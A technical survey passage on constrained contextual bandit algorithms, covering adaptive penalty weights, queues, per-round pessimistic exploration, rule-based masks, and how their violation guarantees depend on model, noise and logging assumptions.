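The bound on violations also requires a limit on the weight. The limit comes from the Slater margin m, the distance by which some available policy is sure to stay below the budget. In the running example, A provides a margin of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the weight exceeds 1/m, the safe policy scores above 1, and no policy that uses up the budget can match it. The system then plays a policy that stays below the budget, and the weight falls. The weight therefore never exceeds 1/m + η, and with η = 1/√T the signed violation is at most √T/m + 1.

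For the running example, this bound is about 7,900, far above the roughly 243 that the system accumulates. Costs can't be negative, so the margin is never larger than the budget, and a strict budget always makes 1/m large.

### Learning the rewards and costs by regression

In practice, a system has to learn its rewards and costs. Several recent papers predict these with an online regression method, such as a linear model or a neural network. They combine the predicted rewards and costs and feed the result into SquareCB, which uses the exploration rule that Foster and Rakhlin favour. All assume realizability, meaning that the functions the regression method can learn include the true expected rewards and costs. Their bounds depend on U, a limit on the total squared prediction error. For a linear model with d features, U is of order d log T.

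*Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) sets up a repeated game between two algorithms. In each round, one algorithm sets a penalty weight, and the other picks an action given that weight. The action algorithm receives the reward minus the weighted excess cost. The weight algorithm is designed to minimize that payoff, so it raises the weight when costs exceed the budget. If both algorithms have low regret, their average play approaches the best policy within the budget.

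In the notation used here, the weight can go up to 2/m, so the operator has to know m. Their theorem bounds the total realised cost minus the total budget, so it covers violations that actually occur, but rounds under budget can still offset rounds over budget. Their best rate also requires the total budget to grow in proportion to T.

They further assume that contexts come independently from one distribution, and they justify this with an example. A learner with a fixed total budget sees medium-value contexts in the first half of the run, then either only high-value or only low-value contexts in the second half. The learner can't predict which it will see, so whether it spends its budget early or saves it, it does much worse than the best policy in one of the two cases.

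*Stochastic Constrained Contextual Bandits via Lyapunov Optimization Based Estimation to Decision Framework* (Guo and Liu, 2024) removes the need to know m. Its algorithm keeps a virtual queue, a running total of excess cost that falls when costs are below the budget, and the weight on cost grows with the length of the queue. This is another form of the Lagrangian update. The idea comes from stochastic control, where engineers keep real queues stable by limiting the growth of a function such as the squared length. *A Lyapunov-Based Methodology for Constrained Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (2021) uses this technique to design constrained bandit algorithms. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) adds a small amount to the queue in every round, which has the same effect as slightly lowering the budget.

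Guo and Liu prove a bound equal to the smaller of √(TU)/m² and T^(3/4)·U^(1/4), up to constants and logarithms. With U = 1 and a margin of m = 0.04, the first expression comes to about 198,000 after 100,000 rounds, which is more than one violation per round, and the second comes to about 5,600. So for a budget as strict as the one in the running example, the margin doesn't improve their bound until the run is far longer.

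Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, allow contexts to arrive in any order or to depend on the learner's past actions. Their main results compare the learner with the best policy that meets the budget in every round, which avoids the dilemma of whether to spend or save. The weight on cost is 2Q/V, where Q is the queue and V = √(KTU) for K actions. In the running example with U = 1, V is about 548, so Q has to reach 211 before the weight is large enough for C and B to tie. Even a system that knew all rewards and costs would play C about 843 times before Q got that large.

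The general rate is T^(3/4) instead of √T because the proof has to allow for a learner that earns far more than the benchmark by exceeding the budget. The rate improves to √T if regret is never negative. But a learner that plays C too often has negative regret, so this condition excludes the case that should worry the operator most.

They also obtain a √T bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the benchmark uses only actions that never break the constraint. For this result, they count any cost below the budget as zero excess, so rounds under budget can't offset violations. No action in the running example qualifies, since even A breaks the constraint in 1% of rounds. A recommender with a fixed list of forbidden films qualifies if it always has an allowed film to offer and observes each violation. With a budget of zero, the theorem then limits the expected number of forbidden recommendations.

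The queue in that paper is a running total, which can fall below zero after a series of low-cost rounds. The weight 2Q/V would then be negative, and the system would favour high-cost actions. *Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) stops the queue at zero. The queue then equals the largest signed violation over any stretch of rounds ending in the current one, so a bound on the queue limits the excess in every stretch of the run. A long period below the budget can no longer offset a later block of violations. The bound still allows steady alternation between costs above and below the budget, because no stretch accumulates much excess.

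Sarkar and Sinha also prove that the dilemma of spending or saving forces a learner with low regret to exceed the budget in the worst case. If contexts are arbitrary and the benchmark may spread a total budget B over the run as it likes, the learner must exceed B by a factor of order log(T/B). The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on K.

| Work | Contexts | Condition | Regret | Signed violation |
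|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slivkins and colleagues | Independent | Known m, budget proportional to T | √T/m | √T/m |
| Slivkins and colleagues | Independent | Some policy meets the budget | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| Guo and Liu | Independent | Unknown m | Smaller of √(TU)/m² and T^(3/4)·U^(1/4) | Same |
| Sarkar and Sinha | Arbitrary | Benchmark meets the budget in every round | T^(3/4)·U^(1/4) | T^(3/4)·U^(1/4) |
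| Sarkar and Sinha | Arbitrary | Same, with unknown m | T^(3/4)·U^(1/4) | √(TU)/m, averaged over the run |
| Sarkar and Sinha | Arbitrary | Benchmark never risks a violation | √(TU) | √(TU), without offsetting |

Pandit and colleagues say in a footnote that the October 2026 version of Sarkar and Sinha's second paper also bounds one-sided violation, using a technique very different from their own.

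### The smallest weight that meets the budget

A multiplier or a queue carries past savings forward. Pandit and colleagues instead compute the weight afresh in every round from the current predictions:

1. The learner works out the probabilities that SquareCB would assign to the actions at weight 0. If their predicted cost is within the budget, it uses them.
2. Otherwise it tries the highest permitted weight, the cap 2/m. If the predicted cost is still above the budget, it plays with the weight at the cap.
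3. In all other cases it looks for the smallest weight that brings the predicted cost down to the budget.
4. If the predicted cost jumps from above the budget to below it at that weight, the learner mixes the probabilities from just before and just after the jump so that the predicted cost equals the budget.

Step 3 searches for the weight by bisection. The learner tests the midpoint of the interval from 0 to the cap, keeps the half in which the predicted cost crosses the budget, and repeats. This works because a higher weight never raises the predicted cost. With a cap of 50, as in the running example, twenty halvings locate the weight to within 0.00005.

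Without exploration, the predicted cost in the running example drops from 0.30 to 0.04 at the penalty weight where C and B tie. Mixing C and B at that weight gives C a probability of 3.8%, the same share it got when the Lagrangian update alternated between them. Because the mix now applies in every round, the one-sided violation is zero. With SquareCB's exploration, the predicted cost passes smoothly through 0.05, so no mixing is needed.

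The proof starts from SquareCB's guarantee that the learner's blended score stays close to that of the best policy within the budget. This gives

regret + Σ μₜ(cₜ − b) ≤ R, with R of order √(KTU)/m.

If the predictions are accurate, each round falls into one of three cases: the weight is 0 and the cost is within the budget, the cost equals the budget, or the weight is at the cap and the cost is above the budget. In every case μₜ(cₜ − b) equals the cap times the one-sided excess. The sum of these terms over all rounds is therefore 2/m times the one-sided violation, less an allowance for prediction errors. Under the Lagrangian update, rounds with a positive weight and a cost below the budget would reduce this sum.

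Regret can still be negative, but exceeding the budget raises the reward by at most the shadow price λ\* per unit of excess. The shadow price is at most 1/m, because tightening the budget by m lowers the reward by at least λ\*m and can't lower it by more than 1. So at least 2/m − 1/m = 1/m times the violation remains on the left-hand side. Multiplying by m cancels the margin in R, so the one-sided violation is of order √(KTU), whatever the margin. Regret is of order √(KTU)/m, and the same holds if it counts only the rounds whose reward is below the benchmark's.

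Because of the cap, exploration loses a lot of reward when the margin is small. Suppose the regression error is 5 for both rewards and costs, and the overall failure probability is 0.05. For 100,000 rounds of the running example, the theorem's formula then gives so much exploration that even a learner with perfect predictions would play A in 59% of rounds, B in 30% and C in 11%. Its expected cost would be 0.05, but its reward would be 0.562, less than the 0.60 from always playing B. Pandit and colleagues tune the exploration rate in their experiments because the regression error is unknown in practice.

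Their main theorem also requires the learner to know the distribution of contexts, since the budget applies to the average over contexts. A second version applies the budget to the predicted cost in the current context alone. It doesn't use the distribution, allows contexts in any order and keeps the same rates, but it requires every context to have some policy that stays below the budget by m. For the recommender with child viewers, this version would count every round in which a child faces a risk above 5% as a violation, even if the average over all viewers is within the budget.

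### Simulations with a drone and a building

This work is a preprint, and Pandit and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In one test, the learner uses a quadrotor drone's starting state and payload to pick one of six controllers to bring it to a height of 1 metre while random forces act on it. The loss is the tracking error, and the cost is how far the drone rises above the target, with a budget of 1.75 cm on average. In the other, the learner uses a day's weather forecast to pick one of eight thermostat schedules for a building. The loss is energy use, and the cost is discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours outside the range from 21 to 25.5 °C, with a budget of 10 kelvin-hours per day.

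Over ten runs, the new method had 6 to 9 times lower one-sided violation than two baselines, one with a Lagrangian update and one with Sarkar and Sinha's queue. On the quadrotor, its regret, counting only rounds where it did worse than the benchmark, was 57, compared with 94 for the Lagrangian method and 88 for the queue. On the building, it had the lowest regret from about episode 7,000 on.

Much of the difference arose early, because both baselines start with a weight of zero and exceed the budget until the weight has grown. On the quadrotor, this phase took about 10,000 of the 200,000 episodes and produced more than half of the baselines' violation. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes. Afterwards, the baselines' weights varied about three times as widely as the new method's, and their policies crossed the budget about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often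 on the building.

The comparison uses the measure that the new method was built to control, whereas the baselines' theorems limit signed violation. Pandit and colleagues tuned all three methods for the lowest sum of regret and violation, which makes the comparison fairer. The number of episodes is a bigger obstacle to practical use, because the 50,000 episodes on the building would take 137 years at one decision a day.

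A separate test, with five runs per setting, varied the cap on the penalty weight. With a cap of 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29 throughout the run against a budget of 10, because the weight could not reach the building's shadow price of 0.31. Energy use was lower than the benchmark's, but only because the system exceeded the discomfort budget. With a cap of 5 or 10, discomfort settled close to the budget after about 2,500 simulated days, or almost seven years. A cap of 100 also kept discomfort near the budget, but energy use was slightly higher because the learner explored more.

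The method doesn't need the shadow price, but it needs a margin the operator can rely on. Pandit and colleagues suggest deriving this margin from a safe fallback controller. When they tightened the quadrotor's budget to 0.5 cm, just above the 0.44 cm that the safest choice of controllers achieves, the cap rose to about 700. After 20,000 episodes, the average overshoot was still only within 0.05 cm, or 10%, of the budget. Regret had reached 104, compared with 2 at a budget of 2 cm.

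### What a √T bound promises

As with √T regret, a violation bound of order √T means the average excess per round shrinks towards zero, while the total may keep growing. If the one-sided violation is 2√T, for example, it is 63 after 1,000 rounds, 632 after 100,000 and 6,325 after ten million, while the average excess falls from 0.063 to 0.0063 and then to 0.0006. These violations are in addition to those the budget permits.

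If the excess follows this curve from the start, a tenth of it falls in the first 1% of the run and half in the first quarter. The theorems don't guarantee this pattern, because they bound only the total for a run whose length the operator has fixed in advance. A learner could reach the whole 632 by playing C in the first 2,530 rounds. Restarting the system also raises the total allowed. Ten separate runs of 10,000 rounds could each have an excess of 200, or 2,000 altogether, because the learner has to start from the beginning each time.

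Because of its constants, Pandit and colleagues' theorem rules out little over 100,000 rounds. With the regression error and failure probability assumed above, it limits the one-sided violation in the running example to about 20,300, while playing C in every round would produce 25,000. After ten million rounds, if the regression error stayed the same, the limit would be about 203,000, or 0.02 per round, compared with 2.5 million for C alone. The simulations suggest that actual violations are far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

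An operator can compensate for the excess by giving the algorithm a lower budget than the real one. Slivkins and colleagues show that this can reduce the signed violation to zero without changing the order of the regret, if the margin and the budget per round stay constant as the run gets longer. In the ten-million-round example, a target of 0.029 per round would keep the expected total below 5% of all rounds. For 100,000 rounds, no target is low enough to guarantee this, because the theorem's limit on the excess is 0.2 per round, four times the budget of 0.05.

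## Keeping the constraint in every round

The adjustable weights described above let a learner exceed the budget while it learns, and the theorems about them bound the total excess. A third group of methods keeps the expected cost within the budget in every round, including the first, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, for a small δ. Under this rule, the learner can't simply play an untried action to find out what it does, so it gives up some reward while it learns instead of exceeding the budget.

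### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

These methods share a procedure that the learner repeats in every round:

1. The learner builds two confidence sets from its data, one for the reward and one for the cost.
2. For each policy, it works out the highest expected cost that the cost set allows. It keeps only the policies for which this worst case is within the budget.
3. Among these, it plays the policy with the highest expected reward under the most favourable values in the reward set.
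4. It observes the outcome and updates both sets.

As with CLUCB's safety check, every policy that passes step 2 is within its limit as long as the confidence set contains the true values. But this test doesn't include past rounds, so the learner can't build up a surplus and use it later. As data accumulate, the worst-case values fall and more policies pass.

In the first round there are no data, and step 2 rejects everything that might exceed the budget. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore call a known safe action "absolutely necessary". Its cost must also be strictly below the budget, by some margin m, which the learner can risk on untried actions. If the safe action used up the whole budget, mixing in even a little of an action that might cost more would fail the test, and the learner could never explore.

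Pessimism still helps when no safe action is available, but it no longer prevents all violations. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study a problem with minimum revenues in which the learner may miss the minimum in some rounds. With pessimistic revenue estimates in the constraint, one-sided violation grows only with a power of log T, and regret grows with √T. With optimistic estimates, violation grows with √T, and regret grows only with a power of log T.

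### Mixing in an untried action

Suppose the operator in the running example knows that A breaks the constraint in 1% of rounds and knows nothing about B. At worst, B always breaks it. If the learner plays B with probability p and A otherwise, the probability of breaking the constraint in a round is at most 0.01(1 − p) + p. This is within the budget of 0.05 when p is at most 0.04/0.99, or about 4%.

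Suppose that 1,000 plays of B have produced 40 violations. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average of independent outcomes between 0 and 1 can be from its expected value. With a failure probability of 0.001, it limits B's violation rate to

0.04 + √(ln 1000 / (2 · 1000)) ≈ 0.099.

The permitted share is then 0.04/(0.099 − 0.01), or about 45%. The learner can play B alone only once the upper limit falls to 0.05, which takes about 34,500 observations. The table assumes that the observed rate stays at 0.04 and that the learner always plays B as often as permitted.

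| Observations of B | Upper limit on B's violation rate | Permitted share of B | Average rounds needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.226 | 19% | 920 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 45% | 3,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 82% | 16,700 |
| 34,500 | 0.050 | 100% | 43,100 |

B's share grows quickly at first because a few observations rule out the worst possibilities. The last step is slow because B's true rate is only 0.01 below the budget. Along the way, the learner plays A about 8,600 times and loses about 860 units of reward compared with playing B throughout. It also leaves most of the budget unused at the start, when B's share is 4% and the true expected cost is only about 0.011, because it has too little data to establish that cost.

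A complete method would take longer, because B and C have to share the 4% at the start, and a limit that may fail with probability 0.001 each time is not reliable over 100,000 rounds. To cover B and C in all rounds with a total failure probability of 0.05, the learner has to set each limit's failure probability to 0.05/200,000. It then needs about 76,000 observations before it can play B alone, and it would collect them only around round 95,000, even if it never tried C.

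Much of this delay comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which treats a rare event as if it varied as much as a coin toss. A Chernoff bound for yes-or-no outcomes accounts for the low rate and reduces the 76,000 observations to about 13,500, and the 34,500 at a failure probability of 0.001 to about 6,100. When the budget is strict, the confidence bound can therefore matter more than the algorithm.

Mixing satisfies only the looser form of the constraint, which limits the expected cost before the learner draws an action. If the learner draws B in the first round, that user faces an unknown risk. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that when the actions are unrelated, no learner can satisfy the stricter form, which limits the cost of the drawn action. The learner can't find out anything about B by playing A, and the first play of B might exceed the limit, so the learner would have to play A forever.

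### Learning about actions from their neighbours

The stricter form is possible when actions share features, because trying a cautious version of an action then provides information about a bolder one. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, give the example of managing electricity demand to reduce costs without ever violating the grid's operating limits.

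In their model, an action is a list of numbers x, and its expected loss is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The limit applies to a second sum, which uses the same weights on x multiplied by a known matrix. The learner never observes this second sum, but it can estimate the weights from the losses and use them to estimate the sum.

Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts with actions near x = 0, which corresponds to doing nothing and is always safe. These actions are small enough to stay within the limit for any weights up to a known maximum length. In the first phase, the learner picks among them at random to estimate the weights in every direction. In the second, it follows the optimistic-pessimistic procedure above.

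The proof has to account for a loss that doesn't occur in ordinary bandits. When the best safe action lies outside the region that the learner can certify as safe, the learner has to choose a worse one. The size of this loss depends on the slack Δ, the distance between the limit and the constrained quantity at the best safe action. If Δ is positive and known, a first phase of length order log T/Δ² is enough to certify the best action, and regret is of order √T, up to logarithms. If Δ is zero or unknown, the regret bound is of order T^(2/3).

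The case Δ = 0 matters most. In a linear problem with a convex set of actions, if the best safe action doesn't reach the limit, removing the limit wouldn't increase the best achievable reward. In the running example, the best mix of B and C uses up the budget exactly, so Δ = 0. Ignoring constants, the worse rate means a regret of 2,154 after 100,000 rounds instead of 316. Amani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could do better.

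Two later papers achieve the √T rate without requiring slack. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) do so by drawing randomly from the plausible weights, and they attribute their method's faster expansion of the safe region to this randomness. In their paper on conservative bandits, Moradipari and colleagues report that they can adapt their algorithm to the setting of Amani and colleagues with regret of order √T log T.

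Safe-LUCB is of limited use for behavioural constraints because it assumes that the constraint depends on the same unknown weights as the reward, through a known matrix. When the constraint is independent of the reward, as with films forbidden to a child, no known matrix relates the two, and the learner needs separate feedback on the constraint.

### What a thin margin costs

Pacchiano and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) give reward and cost separate weights, and the learner observes both the reward and the cost after each action. The available actions can change from round to round, which makes the method contextual. Besides the usual assumptions about linearity, noise and bounded weights, they need a safe action available in every round, with known reward r₀ and cost c₀. Its margin is m = b − c₀.

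For the stricter form of the constraint, they also assume that the learner can blend every action with the safe one in any proportion. This holds for a medicine that a doctor can give at any dose, if giving none is safe, but not for a choice between two films. Their algorithm for this case, LC-LUCB, uses a much larger bonus for uncertain rewards than an ordinary optimistic learner does.

To see why, suppose the learner's estimate of the best action's cost has a margin of error w. The pessimistic test may reject that action, but it still accepts a blend that contains at least a share m/(m + 2w) of it. With m = 0.04 and w = 0.02, that is half. The rest of the blend is the safe action, so the learner gives up at most about 2w(1 − r₀)/m in reward. Without compensation for this loss, the blend might look worse than a mediocre action that the learner already knows well, and the learner might never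 collect the data that would let it increase the share. LC-LUCB therefore multiplies the bonus for uncertain rewards by

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/m.

With action A's values, r₀ = 0.50 and m = 0.04, the factor is 26. This makes the chosen action's optimistic reward at least as high as the true reward of the best safe action. The cost set doesn't need enlarging, so the extra optimism doesn't affect safety.

The regret bound contains the same factor and is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/m) · d√T, up to logarithms, where d is the number of features. A safe action with a low reward or a small margin therefore makes learning harder. One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, but the theorem is clear.

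Part of this price is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least

max { d√T / (8e²), (1 − r₀) / (21m²) },

provided the run is long enough. With three features, 100,000 rounds and the values of A, the two terms are about 16 and 15. Halving the margin to 0.02 raises the second to about 60. If r₀ is at most 0.5 and the margin is only of order 1/√T, regret has to grow in proportion to T in the worst case. The lower bound is far below what LC-LUCB guarantees, and it is still open whether the dependence on 1/m² is exact.

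For separate actions such as A, B and C, Pacchiano and colleagues use the looser form. In each round, their algorithm OPB solves a small linear programme to find the mix with the highest optimistic reward whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. Its regret bound is of order √(KT) · (1 − r₀)/m. In the running example this is about 6,800 before constants and logarithms, compared with a loss of about 10,800 from playing A in every round. Over 100,000 rounds, the bound therefore guarantees a modest improvement at best, and probably none once its constants are included. The safety guarantee still holds from the first round.

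The operator has to know beforehand that the safe action is safe, but doesn't need exact values of r₀ and c₀. The learner can first play that action until its estimates of both are good enough, at a regret of order log(T/δ) · (1 − r₀)/m² when the margin is thin. With several constraints, the smallest margin determines the bound, so one tight limit can slow down learning for all the others.

LC-LUCB can also be hard to compute. It is practical when the possible actions lie on a limited number of lines leading out from the safe action, but for the looser form with general features, the optimisation may be intractable. In simulations with ten features, LC-LUCB stayed within the limit and had lower regret than the Thompson sampling method of Moradipari, Amani and colleagues at budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both learned more slowly at the tighter budgets. These results are averages over only ten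 runs, and the simulations were built so that the linear model was correct.

Some methods that set a limit in each round still allow breaches. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) sets a floor on reward relative to a baseline and bounds the expected number of rounds below it by order d, up to logarithmic factors.

### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

All the limits so far in this section apply to expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead require the realised cost in each round to stay at or below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding τ in a single round.

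Their learner sees a patient's features x and chooses a dose between 0 and 1. A known, increasing function g converts the dose into the strength of its effect, with g = 0 at dose zero and g = 1 at the full dose. The reward and the cost are

g(dose) · (r(x) + noise) and g(dose) · (c(x) + noise).

The dose scales both the average effect and the noise, so higher doses have less predictable results. Dose zero has exactly zero cost, so the model already includes a safe action and the operator doesn't need to supply one.

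A dose meets the requirement if

g(dose) · (c(x) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ limits the spread of the noise. Suppose a patient's expected toxicity at the full dose is 0.4, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. A limit on expected cost would allow the full dose, although it has a 31% chance of exceeding the threshold. With δ = 0.01, the formula allows only a strength of 0.50. The actual chance of exceeding the threshold is then about 0.12%, well below the permitted 1%, because the formula has to cover every noise distribution with that spread. If the learner knew that the noise was normal, it could go up to 0.58.

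The learner doesn't know c(x), so it uses the highest value that its confidence set allows. The set itself may be wrong, with a separate probability δ′. More data narrows the set and raises the permitted dose, but a δ of 0.01 still allows about 100 unsafe outcomes in 10,000 rounds.

Lowering δ reduces the permitted dose less than one might expect. Ignoring estimation error, setting δ to 0.05/10,000 gives a 95% chance of no unsafe outcome in any of 10,000 rounds. For this patient, that lowers the permitted strength from 0.50 to 0.36. This works because a lower dose makes each outcome milder. If every violation counts as 1, as in the running example, the learner can only make violations rarer.

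The learner can also start with the first patient. If expected toxicity at the full dose is known to be at most 1, the formula allows that patient a strength of 0.31, whatever their features. After each treatment, the learner divides the observed reward and cost by g, which gives an ordinary linear regression problem.

This step depends on the strong assumption that the noise shrinks along with the dose, which makes any positive dose, however small, as informative as the full dose. A laboratory test or thermometer has some error that doesn't shrink with the dose, so a very small dose would reveal little. The learner would then have to stay at low doses for longer, or take more risk to learn at the same speed.

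Regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, with a factor that grows as the threshold gets tighter. The bound doesn't depend on δ, because regret is measured against the best policy that meets the same limit on realised cost. Regret therefore doesn't include the reward lost to the stricter limit. In the example, the comparison policy gives the patient only half the effect of the full dose. Dragazis and Pacchiano also extend the method to non-linear rewards and costs, for which the bound depends on how many observations are needed before past data determine the predictions for new contexts.

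In their simulations, the new method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, or about two of the 10,000 in each run, at every threshold from 0.1 to 1.0. An expected-cost method exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds according to their table, but the range in their text is 12% to 23%. The simulations used random weights and contexts with five or ten features, and five random seeds for each setting.

The expected-cost method was designed to limit expected cost, not realised cost. When it raises the expected cost to the threshold, symmetric noise pushes the realised cost over the threshold about half the time. The description of the test omits δ, so one can't tell how cautious the new method was relative to the risk it tolerated.

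The second test used NASA measurements of ageing lithium-ion batteries. Current replaced the dose, the change in voltage was the reward, and temperature was the cost. A language model converted the previous five time steps into a context of 2,048 numbers. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half of the data, roughly 100,000 samples, and treated the fitted weights as the true ones when they ran the algorithm on the rest.

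The linear assumption therefore held by construction, even though the contexts came from real batteries. The paper reports regret for this test but not constraint violations. The test shows that the algorithm can learn with thousands of features, but not whether it would keep a real battery below a temperature limit. The paper leaves tests in clinical settings to future work.

### Constraints that are known as rules

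The learner needs none of this if the constraint is a rule it can check before acting, such as a parent's list of forbidden genres for each age group. In each round, the system removes the films that the rule forbids for the current viewer, and the bandit algorithm chooses among the rest. Engineers call this filter a mask.

A mask prevents every violation of the rule, in realised as well as expected cost, from the first round on. The guarantee has no failure probability because the system doesn't have to estimate the constraint, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy or on how the learner explores. In the film experiment of Balakrishnan and colleagues, the system made no errors when it applied the known constraint this way. Any algorithm that accepts a different list of actions in each round can use a mask, and its regret bound then compares it with the best permitted choice.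 The linear methods of Pacchiano and colleagues already allow the list to change.

The rule has to determine whether each action is allowed in every context, using only what the system observes before it acts. A mask based on age fails if several family members share an account, unless every viewer is treated as a child, which would be safe but would block many films that adults are allowed to watch. The rule must also leave at least one action available in every context. If a hospital prohibits every available treatment for some patient, the system needs another option, such as referring the case to a doctor.

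Many constraints don't take this form. Nobody can look up whether a particular notification will make a user opt out, or whether a patient will react badly to a drug. In the running example, even A breaks the constraint in 1% of rounds, so a mask that ruled out every violation would leave no action to play. A rule may also exist only in the judgement of a parent or doctor who can label examples but can't write down a complete definition. The system then has to learn the rule from those labels, and the mask will repeat any errors in what it learned.

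An operator can combine the two approaches by masking the actions a rule clearly forbids and applying the pessimistic test to the rest. The learner then doesn't have to use up its margin finding out what the operator already knows.

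## What the guarantees assume about a deployed system

The guarantees of conservative, adaptive and per-round methods assume that the model can represent the truth, the noise stays within a stated bound, the learner observes the violations, the baseline or safe action is what the operator thinks it is, and the environment stays the same. The failure probability δ covers bad luck in the data but not a false assumption. If the model is wrong, a guarantee with δ = 0.001 can fail in every deployment. The damage from a false assumption depends largely on whether the method keeps comparing its predictions with the observed costs.

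### A model that cannot represent the truth

A confidence set relies on the assumption that the model is correct for some choice of its parameters. If it isn't, more data shrink the set around the closest fit, which is still wrong. Suppose the model has no feature for age, and B's violation rate of 0.04 is an average of 0.16 for children, who are a fifth of the viewers, and 0.01 for adults. The upper limit on B's rate then falls towards 0.04 for every viewer. A per-round method eventually accepts B as within the budget of 0.05, even though each child faces more than three times the permitted risk. If children make up half the audience during the school holidays, even the average rises to 0.085.

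The error shows up when the operator compares predicted and observed violations by group. In 1,000 rounds with children, the model predicts 40 violations and about 160 occur. The totals over all viewers agree, so checking only the totals would miss the error. The operator needs to know the viewers' ages for this comparison even if the model doesn't use them.

A wrong model affects adaptive methods differently. Suppose the model can't represent C's violation rate and always predicts 0.20 instead of 0.30. The method of Pandit and colleagues computes its weight from predictions, so it exceeds the budget by about 0.006 in every round, as the exact penalty did with the same error, and more data don't help. The Lagrangian update uses the actual costs, so each round of C still raises the weight by the full amount. The weight settles near 1.25, where B and C tie under the wrong prediction, and C's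 share returns to the correct 1 in 26. A fixed weight of 1 doesn't adjust for the error, so the system plays C in every round.

Observed outcomes can also protect a conservative method from a wrong model. CLUCB uses its model to estimate the rewards of all its past trials, so a wrong model can overestimate thousands of rounds at once. The variant by Garcelon and colleagues adds up the rewards it received and uses the model only to estimate the next candidate's reward. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the allowance for noise is correct, even a useless model can bring the expected total at most one unit below the minimum, because the next check replaces the prediction with the actual reward. The same argument applies to compliance if the learner observes it.

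A richer model, such as a neural network, is the obvious fix, but Deb and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover networks of practical size.

The guarantees also depend on the assumed relation between dose and effect. Dragazis and Pacchiano use the same dose-effect curve for every patient and suggest estimating it from earlier studies. Their formula allowed the patient in the previous section half of the full effect, with a 0.12% chance of exceeding the toxicity threshold. If the dose chosen for that effect instead produces three quarters of the full effect, the chance rises to about 9%, above the operator's 1% limit.

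### Noise beyond the stated bound

The same formula depends on a bound on the noise's spread. If the true standard deviation is 0.4 and the operator entered 0.2, the patient's chance of exceeding the threshold rises from 0.12% to 6.5%. Dragazis and Pacchiano say that an operator who doesn't know the bound can use a valid upper estimate instead. Such an estimate is hard to get when the worst reactions are rare. A severe reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 is absent from about 90% of samples of 100 patients.

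If the stated spread is too small, too many outcomes will fall far from their predictions. When the bound is right, at most 2.2% of outcomes should differ from their predictions by more than three times the stated spread. If the differences are normally distributed with twice the stated spread, about 13% will.

Das and colleagues also let the spread of outcomes differ between actions, users and periods, as when a fertiliser's effect is more erratic in a dry season. Their regret bound grows with the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Costs of 0 and 1 avoid the problem because they are bounded.

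Methods without confidence sets do not rely on a noise bound that could be wrong, but extreme outcomes still affect them. One very large observed cost raises a Lagrangian weight by the step size times that cost, which may make the system needlessly cautious for many rounds.

### Violations that go unrecorded or arrive late

Logs are often ambiguous about what happened. In *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, Bastani, Harsha and colleagues analyse an airline's emails to 130,510 members of its loyalty programme. If a customer didn't click, the log looks the same whether the recommendation was bad or the customer had already stopped responding to the emails.

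If the log in the running example records only half of all violations, adaptive and per-round methods still keep the recorded rate within 0.05, but the true rate can reach 0.10, or 10,000 violations in 100,000 rounds. With a fixed penalty weight of 1, C now scores 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 and B scores 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, so the system switches to C and commits 30,000 violations. The missing records don't affect a conservative constraint on reward, which doesn't limit violations even when the log is complete.

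If the operator knows that half of violations go unrecorded, halving the budget to 0.025 corrects the adaptive and per-round methods, and doubling the weight corrects the penalty. Neither correction works if the unrecorded share differs between actions. If the log misses nine out of ten of C's violations and none of B's, C's violation rate appears to be 0.03. C then looks both safer and more profitable than B, and every method that relies on the log eventually chooses it.

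Late reports cause a different problem for adaptive weights. Take the Lagrangian update with a step of 0.5, and suppose every cost arrives 1,000 rounds late. The weight stays at zero until the first report, so the system plays C for 1,007 rounds. By then, 1,000 reports on C are still outstanding, and they push the weight up to about 126 as they arrive. The system plays A for about 7,100 rounds until the weight has fallen, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over a cycle is 0.046, which is within the budget. But the one-sided violation in 100,000 rounds is about 3,200 instead of 963, and the average reward drops from 0.61 to 0.54. With a step of 0.003, the weight peaks near 1.6 and the system never plays A, though it starts with almost 2,000 rounds of C.

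If a per-round method treats missing outcomes as unknown, it stays safe when reports are late, because it only has less data to learn from. But if a side effect takes a month to appear and the log shows 0 until somebody reports it, all recent treatments look harmless. The operator can remove this bias by waiting the full month before using any outcome, although this slows learning.

If the log is unreliable, someone can audit a random sample of rounds. If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent audits find no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 audits with no violations, or about 4,700 if one violation is found.

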